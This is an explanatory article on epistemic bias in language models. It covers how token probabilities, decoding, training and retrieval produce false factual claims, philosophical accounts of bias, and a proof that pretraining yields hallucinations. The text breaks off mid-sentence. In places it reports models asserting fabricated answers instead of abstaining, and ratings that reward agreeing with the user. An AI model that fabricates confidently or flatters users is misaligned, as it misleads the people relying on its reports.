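# Epistemic bias in AI-generated knowledge: how language models distort what they report as true

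## How a language model arrives at a factual claim

Epistemic bias in AI-generated knowledge is the tendency of language models to err in particular directions when they report something as true ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. People now ask these systems questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a librarian, and get confident, grammatical answers. To produce an answer, the model computes which pieces of text are likely to come next, software picks one, and the cycle repeats. This procedure produces both true and false sentences, and on its own it includes no step for checking facts, as an encyclopedia's editor would check a date before printing it.

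Suppose a small road bridge called Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1934. Two web pages mention it: a parish history that gives the correct year and a council list that wrongly gives 1932. A user asks a language model, "What year did Pellow Mill Bridge open?" The bridge and all the probabilities given for it are invented.

### Tokens and probabilities

A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the question into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, one token is three-quarters of an English word (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, 2026). A rare name like "Pellow" would probably be split into two tokens. All tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

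Tokenisers also split up years. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, found that the tokenisers of GPT and Llama 3 models typically split dates into groups of three digits, those of OLMo models into pairs, and those of Qwen and Gemma models into single digits. More splitting was associated with accuracy drops of up to ten points on uncommon dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that splitting is only weakly linked to errors in English, German and Chinese, and is a serious problem mainly in languages with little training text. For an English question about a bridge, splitting matters mostly because it determines the steps in which the model produces the answer. A model that splits years into pairs of digits produces "1934" in two steps, first "19" and then "34".

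Everything the model receives for one answer (the question, the operator's instructions, any earlier conversation) makes up its context. From the context the model computes a long list of numbers, and it compares this list with another, learned in training, for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison yields one raw score per token. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

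*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets.

Suppose the answer so far is "Pellow Mill Bridge opened in". The model gives "19" a probability of 0.80 and "18" a probability of 0.14, with scraps for everything else. Once "19" is in place, the last two digits look like this:

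| Next token | Probability at *T* = 1 | Its stretch of a line from 0 to 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "32" | 0.22 | 0.00–0.22 | 0.45 |
| "34" (correct) | 0.18 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.30 |
| "36" | 0.12 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.13 |
| "28" | 0.10 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.09 |
| the other 96 pairs together | 0.38 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.01 |

Most of this comes from a general pattern, since many of the small road bridges described in texts of this kind were built between the wars. The two pages that mention this bridge slightly raise the scores for both 1934 and 1932. "32" leads "34" by only 0.2 in raw score.

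### Choosing one token

Decoding turns these probabilities into an answer by picking a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable one, so here it gives 1932 on every attempt.

Most chatbots instead sample, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal picture this as a point landing on a line. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1, say 0.47, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. In the table, that token is "36", so the user reads "Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1936." The sentence is grammatical, has the right form for an answer, and names a believable decade, but it is false, and nothing in its wording distinguishes it from the true version. Over many attempts, the correct year would come up about 14 times in 100 (0.80 × 0.18).

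Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the probabilities. At *T* = 0.5, the correct ending rises from 0.18 to 0.30, but the wrong ending "32" rises from 0.22 to 0.45. The answers become more consistent, but the most likely one is still wrong. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature changes how widely decoding explores the probabilities, but not what the model has learned. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes another common setting, top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would remove 1907 and 1981 but keep the four named endings in the table, three of which are wrong.

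The chosen token joins the context, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text. After "1936", a continuation such as "replacing a timber bridge that floods had damaged the previous winter" may become quite likely, since local histories often contain such clauses. The model can therefore add supporting details to a wrong year.

### What training optimises

The figures 0.22 and 0.18 originate in pretraining, the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, the corpus. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "34" a probability of 0.18 at the relevant spot in the parish history, the penalty is 1.71; at 0.90 it would be 0.11. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters,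 the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty a little smaller. It does the same with the council list, where the next token is "32", and neither page is labeled as true or false.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents one family of models, which were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare them for long documents. Two pages about a minor bridge are a negligible share of that text. Where thousands of pages agree, as they do that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, a model that fits the corpus also gets the year right. For obscure facts, a model can fit the corpus well and still be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to some errors even if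 the corpus contains none.

After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model produces receives a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The newest systems still use both stages. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pre-training and reinforcement learning among the work behind that model.

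What a model learns about facts in post-training depends on where the reward comes from. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a usual arrangement in which a program scores tasks that have an objective check, and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, handles tasks with no clear correct answer to compare with. If the developer holds a reference answer of 1934, the reward for the bridge question follows the truth exactly. If the score is based on comparisons by people who didn't know the year, it measures how good an answer looked to them. They may well have preferred a definite "1932" to an answer that admitted ignorance, and ratings can also favour answers that agree with the user.

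### Text added when the question arrives

Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the context. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged but can shift the probabilities a great deal. If the context includes the parish history, the probability of "34" might jump from 0.18 to 0.95. The probability of "32" might jump just as far if the context includes the council list instead, and a model whose answers used to vary between attempts would then consistently give the wrong year. The model can also answer wrongly from a correct page, for example by picking the wrong year from a sentence that gives 1933 for the foundation stone and 1934 for the opening. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that search and similar tools change where checking is needed but do not remove the need for it.

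Step-by-step reasoning also adds text, but the model generates this text itself. Olmo 3 Think, for instance, writes out its intermediate steps at length before its final answer, and every token of them becomes part of the context. This can improve accuracy a lot when each step is easy to get right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers directly, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets such counts right by spelling the word out, which compensates for tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) that don't separate the individual letters.

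The bridge's date can't be worked out step by step. The model's written reasoning might draw on the parish history, which would raise the probability of 1934. It might equally describe a county road programme of 1932 and mention that many small bridges date from it. That paragraph would sound reasonable and could raise the probability of "32" to 0.6, even though it contains no new evidence about this bridge.

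Agreement within the corpus, people's ratings, answer keys and good sources are all proxies for the truth. They can track it, sometimes very closely, but no step in this process compares the sentence with the bridge itself.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

The answer "1936" is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. The term is standard, though the computer scientist Mary Shaw, among others, objects that it treats software as if it had a mind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short account of the research by Kalai and colleagues, classes each response to a question with one right answer as accurate, an error or an abstention.

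Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstentions, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. Its definition also includes refusals of harmful requests, where the reason for declining is not a lack of information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests how models handle questions that have no answer. Its grading instructions count expressing doubt or objecting to the question as abstention, but not answering directly without a caveat.

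The first token of an abstention, such as "I don't know", competes with the tokens that could begin an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this competition in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. Before a model had produced any text, they compared the score of the best token for starting an answer with the score of the best token for starting an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases on average. If the same holds for the bridge question, a model that has already written "opened in" is unlikely to go on to say "I don't know".

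A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A model that gives 100 answers, each at 70% confidence, is calibrated on them if 70 are right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. If only 50 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points, and if 85 are right, it is underconfident by 15. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that calibration is separate from accuracy. Even perfect calibration does not reveal which 30 of the 100 answers are wrong.

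Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, of which 50 are right, and another 100 at 90% confidence, of which 90 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. The calculation ignores the sign of each gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size produce the same figure, and the direction of the error is visible only in the individual groups.

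"Confidence" can refer to the probabilities inside the model, a figure the model states ("I am 80% sure"), or hedging in the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one of these may be well calibrated while another is not. Pretraining tends to calibrate the probabilities, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If answers at 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probabilities would reduce the training penalty, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They measured confidence by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. By this measure, models straight from pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step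 reasoning.

By that measure, confidence in the bridge example is low. The largest group, 1932, would hold about 18 of 100 sampled answers, and a calibrated model would be right on roughly 18% of questions with a similar spread of answers. The user sees only a plain statement that the bridge opened in 1936, with no probabilities.

### Where distortion can enter

| Stage | What it optimises or adds | Distortion it can introduce | At Pellow Mill Bridge |
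|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Fit to the corpus | Guesses where the corpus holds little; errors and skews copied from it | 1932 edges ahead of 1934 |
| Post-training | Probability of highly rated answers | Agreement with the user; conclusions too broad or too sure; less variety | A crisp "1932" crowds out "I don't know" |
| Decoding | One token at a time from the probabilities | A chance error at high temperature; the same error every time at low temperature | 1936 on one attempt, or 1932 on all of them |
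| Retrieval | Documents in the context | Errors copied from a source, or a correct source misread | The council list brings in 1932 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Intermediate text in the context | A weak early step that supports a surer wrong answer | The road programme "explains" 1932 |

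## What makes an error a bias

If a language model dates Pellow Mill Bridge to 1936 on one attempt, it has made an error. Whether it also has a bias depends on its other attempts and on its answers about other bridges. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, so an accidental error is not a bias. A critical review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates this definition with a bent coin, which departs from the standard set by a fair one, and a referee who departs from impartiality by favouring one team.

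A language model has an epistemic bias if, over some class of questions about the world, its answers tend to depart in a particular direction from a stated standard, such as truth or the available evidence. The definition specifies a class of questions because the same tendency can make answers more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. For example, a model that tends to date bridges to the years between the world wars will often be right about small road bridges but will date Victorian bridges too late.

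### Two models with the same score

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions about when bridges opened, and asks each question five times. Both models score 70%, because each answers 70 questions correctly every time and the other 30 incorrectly every time. On each of those 30, Model A gives a different wrong year every time, while Model B repeats the same wrong year.

The table shows what they might answer for Pellow Mill Bridge, which opened in 1934. It also includes Model C, which never gives the same year twice but always gives one that is too late.

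| Model | Five answers | Average error (years) | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1929, 1938, 1931, 1940, 1932 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 1932 five times | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1936, 1937, 1939, 1941, 1942 | +5 | 5.2 | 30.2 |

The last three columns obey a standard identity in statistics:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

The average error measures bias on this question, and the variance measures how much the answers scatter. Model A's errors are all scatter and cancel out, so its average answer is exactly right although no single answer is. Model B's errors are all bias, but it is never off by more than two years, while one of Model A's answers is off by six years. A biased model can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one. Model C is biased even though it never gives the same answer twice.

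Model B can repeat the same wrong answer to each question without having a general bias about bridges. If 15 of its 30 repeated answers are too early and 15 too late, its errors have no overall direction. If 27 are too early and three too late, chance is a poor explanation. A split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 119,000 sets of 30 if each error were equally likely to be early or late. This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If Model B took all 27 early dates from one inaccurate council list, they count as one mistake and are weak evidence about its answers on bridges in other counties.

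Many answers are not numbers, so the tester has to define the direction of an error some other way. For example, a model asked who designed various bridges might name a famous engineer whenever the real designer was obscure. The wrong names would differ from bridge to bridge, but the errors would share a direction, because each engineer named would be more famous than the real designer.

A user who checks an answer by asking again can tell something is wrong when Model A gives five different years, but five identical years from Model B look like confirmation. Switching a model from sampling to greedy decoding can replace varied answers with a single repeated one.

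### Hallucination, incompetence and prejudice

Unlike a hallucination, which is a single statement, a bias is a tendency across many statements. Model A and Model B both hallucinate about Pellow Mill Bridge, but only Model B's errors tend in one direction. One slanted answer doesn't prove that the process behind it is biased. Another review of Kelly's book (Public Discourse, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which ChatGPT is asked for a randomly generated description of the reviewer's philosophical work and produces one that exaggerates its importance. That description could be misleading even if the process that generated it was unbiased. Testing the process for bias would require generating many descriptions and checking whether they exaggerate the work's importance more often than they understate it.

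Some philosophers doubt that being systematic is enough to make an error a bias. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacking player for collisions that are the defender's fault, whichever team is attacking. His mistakes follow a pattern, but he seems incompetent, not biased. Kelly discusses people who systematically mispronounce words or make the same mistake in long division. He replies that he is offering an explication, a more precise concept that may differ from ordinary usage in borderline cases. The reviewer thinks these cases are too central to the ordinary concept for that reply to work.

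The wider sense of "bias" is more useful for factual answers. Dates that are two years early mislead a user equally whether they result from a preference for old bridges or a quirk in how the model handles digits, although the cause matters to anyone who later tries to fix the error.

Social prejudice concerns groups of people and often breaches a moral or legal standard. Epistemic bias can concern things such as bridges, and it need not harm anyone. The same decision can also meet an epistemic standard and breach a moral one. The psychologist Joseph Cesario argued that acting on a stereotype in an experiment might not be an error from a Bayesian perspective, that is, for someone who combines prior probabilities with new information. Seppälä (2022) replied that social psychologists might still have an ethical reason to call such decisions biased, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable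 discrimination. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, distinguish erroneous representation from unfair treatment, and both from violating ideals about how a process should run. One system can have all three faults. In their example, a model that learns geography partly from the output of earlier models can amplify both invented facts and an English-speaking view of the world.

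### Rival standards of correctness

The most obvious standard for a factual answer is truth. The philosopher Hudson calls statistical reasoning biased if it is influenced by factors that make its conclusion less likely to be true, and notes that Heather Douglas and Kevin Elliott define bias as systematic deviation from truth or accuracy. Others judge an answer by whether the available evidence supported it. Someone who requests a summary usually wants it to be faithful to the source, however good or bad the source is. Where informed people disagree, an answer can be judged by whether it represents their disagreement fairly.

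For the year a bridge opened, these standards normally agree. They separate on harder cases:

| Case | Truth | Support by evidence | Fidelity to a source | Fair representation of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but selective answer | Met, sentence by sentence | Breached by the overall impression | Breached, if the source holds what the answer omits | Breached only if the omissions hide a dispute |
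| False answer, well supported in its day | Breached | Met | Met, if it reports the experts of the time correctly | Met, if nearly all of them agreed |
| Equal space for unequal views | Met, sentence by sentence | Breached | Depends on the source's own proportions | Breached |

As an example of a selective answer, suppose a user asks how Pellow Mill Bridge turned out, and the model replies that the bridge came in on budget and shortened the road to market. Both statements are true, but the model leaves out that, according to the parish history, the council twice closed the bridge because of cracks. A defender of the truth standard can say that the reply also implies, falsely, that nothing serious went wrong. But implied claims are harder to pin down and score than stated ones, so a slanted answer can get a perfect score on a test that checks sentences one at a time. A single omission may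 be chance, but if the model keeps leaving out the failures when it summarizes many parish histories, it has a bias, even if every sentence it wrote is true.

Kelly and his reviewer disagree about whether a false answer is biased when the evidence supports it well. People once concluded from the evidence they had that the sun goes round the earth. On the reviewer's reading, Kelly's account makes this a bias because it departs systematically from a norm of truth. The reviewer objects that following misleading evidence is not a bias, because although truth is the goal, the norm thinkers must follow is to fit their beliefs to the evidence.

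Whether a language model's error is a bias also depends on which evidence the model is judged against. If every surviving document gave 1932 until an archivist found the opening programme last week, a model that answers 1932 has followed the evidence available at the time. If the programme was always public but missing from the corpus, the answer fits the training data but not the available evidence. Developers choose the corpus, and it under-represents some bodies of knowledge, so judging a model only against its training data would excuse every distortion that comes from that choice. The available evidence is the better standard, and it does not require a model to know what nobody knew.

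Giving two theories equal space can be a bias when one has much more support. Suppose twenty engineers have studied the cracks, nineteen blame the river for washing out the foundations, one blames lorries, and the model gives each theory a paragraph of the same length. Kelly connects many biases with departures from symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike, and Waters and Honenberger base their definition of bias on it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the requirement covers only relevantly similar cases. A judge, for example, shows no bias by convicting where the evidence of guilt is overwhelming and acquitting where it is not. The two theories about the cracks also differ in a relevant way, because nearly all the engineers support one of them, so symmetry doesn't require giving them equal space.

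Allocating space by the number of experts on each side can also mislead. If all nineteen engineers relied on the same survey of the riverbed, their agreement carries little more weight than that survey. A model that gave the lone engineer one-twentieth of the space would then make that engineer's view seem less plausible than it is. And if the user asks whether the council should spend its money on replacing the bridge, the disagreement is partly about values, so evidence alone can't determine how much space each side deserves.

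Anyone who alleges bias therefore needs to name a standard, and the task usually determines which one. Truth suits questions with checkable answers, while support by evidence suits unsettled ones. Small changes in wording can matter too. "The bridge opened in 1932" repeats the council list's date but is false, whereas "The council list gives 1932" is both faithful to the list and true. In *Varieties of Bias*, a survey of philosophical theories, Johnson (2024) reports that Kelly's account has the advantage of explaining why people who disagree so readily call each other biased, because each judges the other by their own norms. Similarly, two evaluators with different standards can disagree about whether a language model is biased even when they look at the same answers.

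### Bias as a misplaced entitlement

*Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) locates bias in the assumptions from which reasoning starts. It draws on a branch of philosophy which holds that people are "entitled" to some assumptions, meaning that it is reasonable to hold them without evidence because gathering evidence would already rely on them. One example is the assumption that people are generally trustworthy. Someone who tried to confirm it by watching people apparently keep their promises would already be assuming that apparent trustworthiness is a reliable sign of real trustworthiness.

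Mothilal and colleagues define social bias as a misplaced entitlement. A person holds such an entitlement when they treat "Only people from group A are generally trustworthy" as self-evident, even though ordinary reasoning can do without this claim and evidence can count against it.

To measure it, they gave models 2,457 texts that express bias against some group. They asked the models to identify a person to whom each text would be acceptable under a set of logical conditions, and to describe that person by attributes such as gender or nationality. The prompts contained no information about any such person, so the justified answer was "Unknown". GPT-5.1 in its reasoning mode supplied an average of 5.33 attributes per text, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 supplied 0.02. Written reasoning lowered the scores of Olmo 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised those of GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.5.

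In this test, an answer is biased if the evidence does not support it. A model that names a man as the likely admirer of a sexist remark may well be right about most admirers, but Mothilal and colleagues still count the reply as bias because a pattern in a group does not show who a particular individual is. A critic could reply, much as Cesario did, that a probable guess is a sensible response to a request to describe somebody. When the researchers stated in two more places that "Unknown" was acceptable, scores fell substantially for the GPT models but rose for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Most models still scored above zero, so the prompt's wording explains only part of the result.

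The account covers only social bias, but it can easily be extended. Anyone who learns from text has to assume that written records are generally reliable. A misplaced version of that assumption would be that only records in English are generally reliable, and a model could behave as if it held this view without ever stating it. Other epistemic biases don't depend on a general assumption. For example, a model can date 30 bridges too early because it absorbed one bad list. Misplaced entitlement is therefore better understood as one source of epistemic bias than as its definition.

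### The argument that models cannot have epistemic biases

Everything so far assumes that a language model is the sort of thing that can have an epistemic bias. The case against runs as follows:

1. An epistemic bias is a fault in how someone forms, keeps or revises beliefs.
2. Only something with beliefs can have such a fault.
3. A language model computes which text is likely to come next, and nothing in this computation separates true continuations from false ones.
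4. A system that works this way has no beliefs.
5. So a language model cannot have an epistemic bias. It can only produce text that misleads people, who do have beliefs.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe each answer from a language model as a walk through a network of tokens, guided by learned probabilities. They argue that no decoding setting gives this walk an objective connected with truth. In their view, larger models, which estimate the probabilities more finely, model language better but still don't form beliefs about the world.

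Quattrociocchi and colleagues then compare human judgment with a model's processing at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. People start from perception and contact with other people, and they parse situations. They remember events, have motives, and reason about causes. They notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgment, and they answer for their judgments according to values they hold. A model starts from text and splits it into tokens, and the researchers argue that it has only statistical associations at every stage. They conclude that it has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. They also report that post-training can introduce political and gender biases, and they do not claim that models cannot be biased.

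Some philosophers reach a similar view through Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, his technical term for speech produced without concern for its truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention of conveying truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that they are to produce convincing, human-like text. In both cases its output is at least "soft" bullshit, which involves indifference to truth but no attempt to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. "Hard" bullshit includes that attempt, and whether ChatGPT produces it depends on what counts as an intention, which is disputed. They also consider "hallucination" the wrong word, because it suggests a failed perception in a system that never perceived anything, and because the same process produces both true and false sentences.

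A system that is indifferent to truth can still err more in one direction than another, however. An advertiser who does not care whether a claim is true still favours claims that make the product look good. Defenders of the bullshit argument also grant that likely text is often true, so a system can be right more often than chance without aiming at truth. Researchers can still measure how often it errs and in which direction.

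### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term Epistemia for a different concern from the tendency to err, a condition in which the plausibility of language replaces the evaluation of claims. A search engine gives users documents to compare, whereas a model gives them a finished answer that leaves them feeling informed without having weighed anything. They argue that users are prone to this because people treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a mock trial they cite, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible.

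They say that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. It therefore has no direction of error and is not an epistemic bias. They also distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because that term applies only to a source that could in principle deserve trust.

Taken that far, the argument also applies to encyclopedias. A reader who looks up Pellow Mill Bridge in one receives a finished answer without weighing the evidence. The difference must be that an editor weighed it earlier. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, offers a more moderate version that allows for evidence other people have already weighed. A model can reliably pass on information that people have justified, and reliability is one respectable kind of warrant. The model lacks the other kind, a reflective grasp of the reasons.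 Hila worries that people who rely on such answers will lose the habit of understanding why they are true, which would be harmful even if the models stay reliable.

### Replies: instruments, rules and evidence

In measurement science, bias doesn't require belief, so an instrument's bias can be corrected without settling whether the instrument believes anything. *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, from JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines instrumental bias as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value. The table of bridge dates computes average error the same way. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in every test has a bias of +2 degrees.

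An opponent can answer that this is a different sense of the word. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", used to criticise, from a neutral one that applies to coins and dice. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the neutral sense. In reply, Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. Antony (2022), in *The Constructive Role of Bias in Human Life*, starts from the neutral sense, taking a bias to be a bent or tendency, like that of a slightly bent coin.

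The thermometer reply holds even if Berker is right about the word, because the reading is still wrong by a standard. Such a bias is epistemic because people use the output as a report about the world and judge it by a standard for such reports. A bent coin has no epistemic bias, since landing heads doesn't report anything. A thermometer's reading is a report, and so is the sentence "Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1932".

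Johnson gives a reason to doubt that even human bias requires belief. On the functional account that she and Antony defend, a bias is whatever guides a system to one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. For example, people see certain shaded circles as bumps and others as hollows because their visual system processes shading as if light came from above, though few people ever formed the belief that it does. Johnson also compares three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics: a man who openly believes that women are worse at it, a woman who professes equality but finds that the applicant "just seems" unsuitable, and a program trained on the records of past students. All three move from the same input to the same output, but only the first does so through an avowed belief. On this account, biases are more like rules of inference than stored beliefs. Kelly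 disputes that biases generally work by settling what the evidence leaves open, but his definition does not mention belief either.

The remaining reply is that a model's training objective doesn't determine its internal mechanisms, because many different mechanisms could earn the same reward. To predict the date in the many pages that date the Golden Gate Bridge, a model might learn thousands of separate word patterns, or it might store the year once and use it wherever the bridge comes up. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does anything like the second, and some have found signals of truth in models' internal states. Such signals are not beliefs in the full human sense, but they are evidence against the claim that nothing in the computation separates true continuations from false ones.

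The description of training also fits current systems less well than early ones. Post-training against reference answers makes correctness part of the objective, though only for questions that somebody has already answered. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that models have no internal signals of uncertainty, so "I'm not sure" is only a phrase. This is hard to reconcile with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in models straight from pretraining, since the spread of those models' sampled answers carries such a signal.

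Mothilal and colleagues agree that models do not literally hold beliefs, but they still think that training can leave misplaced assumptions in a model's learned representations. If such an assumption works as a rule rather than an opinion, a user should not expect to remove it permanently by arguing with the model. Someone who shows a model the parish history may get 1934 for the rest of that conversation, but the next user may still get 1932.

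## Guessing where training gave no answer

Pellow Mill Bridge has two pages in the corpus, but a language model would probably name an opening year for it even if there were no pages. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which three chatbots were asked, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. In an earlier trial, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

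The dates are scattered, so the errors look random, but the model answers every time. When a fact is in neither the corpus nor the context, the model has grounds only to abstain, so every answer errs in the same direction, by claiming too much. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining leads to guesses even if the corpus has no errors, and because the tests developers later use to judge their models reward guessing.

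### Writing compared with classifying

The argument about pretraining is based on the idea that a model that can't tell true text from false will make mistakes when it tries to write true text.

Suppose a county has 100 bridges, each of which opened in some year from 1900 to 1999, and the only possible texts are sentences such as "Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1934". Pairing every bridge with every year gives 10,000 sentences, of which 100 are true. The training corpus contains only true sentences, sampled from a source that mentions every bridge equally often, but by chance the sample misses 20 bridges. A model trained on this corpus has learned the dates of 80 bridges and has only the names of the other 20. When it writes a sentence, it picks each bridge 1% of the time and gives the year it learned. If it learned none, it picks any of the 100 years with equal probability.

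The researchers turn such a model into a classifier and give it an "is it valid?" test:

1. Draw half of the test items from the source of the corpus and label them valid.
2. Draw the other half at random from all the plausible errors, each with the same chance, and label them errors.
3. Look up the probability that the model gives to each item. If it exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors, the classifier accepts the item as valid. Otherwise it rejects it.
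4. Count the share of items that the classifier gets wrong.

In the county, the cut-off is 1/9,900, or about 0.000101. Each of the 80 learned sentences has a probability of 0.01 and passes. Each sentence about the other 20 bridges has a probability of 0.0001 and just fails. The classifier rejects every false sentence, but it also rejects 20 true ones. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the classifier gets 10% of the whole test wrong.

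Kalai and colleagues prove that this figure sets a minimum for the errors the model writes:

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the classifier gets wrong.
- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in them, here 100 and 9,900.
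- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds the cut-off, and add up their probabilities, once under the model and once under the source of the corpus. δ is the gap between the two totals.

In the county both totals are 0.80, so δ is zero and the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.01 − 0 = 0.19. The model's real error rate is slightly higher, at 19.8%, because it writes about an unlearned bridge 20% of the time and gets the year wrong in 99 of 100 such sentences.

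### Why the bound holds

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cut-off.

Suppose a false sentence is above the cut-off, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. The 9,900 false sentences make up half of the test in equal shares, so accepting this one adds 1/(2 × 9,900) to the classifier's error rate. But the model writes this sentence with a probability greater than 1/9,900. Each false sentence above the cut-off therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

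Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are the true sentences it rejects. True sentences make up half of the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the total probability that the source of the corpus assigns below the cut-off, which is 0.20 in the county. The model's total there can differ from this by at most δ. True sentences can account for very little of the model's total, because there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. False sentences make up the rest. In the county, the 20 rejected true sentences account for 0.002 and the false ones for 0.198.

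The same reasoning works when the model answers questions. The term |*V*|/|*E*| then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. The proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, regardless of its architecture or whether it predicts one token at a time.

### Facts that appear once

The county's error rate comes from the 20 bridges missing from the corpus. A developer can't list the facts that a real corpus lacks, but Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once.

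Suppose the county's corpus has 161 sentences, each drawn at random from the 100 true ones. On average, 20 bridges will never appear, 32 will appear once and 48 will appear more than once. The bridges that appear once account for 32 of the 161 sentences, or 20%, and a new sentence from the same source also has a 20% chance of being about a bridge that the corpus lacks. If a source is still supplying new facts, it probably has many more.

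The best-known consequence of the theory is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a model straight from pretraining should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The errors need not involve the birthdays it saw once, since it may have memorised all of them, but their share helps estimate how many others it never saw. The formal version calculates this share from mentions instead of distinct facts. In the county example, 40% of the bridges mentioned appear only once, but they supply 20% of the sentences, so the estimate is 20%.

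The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

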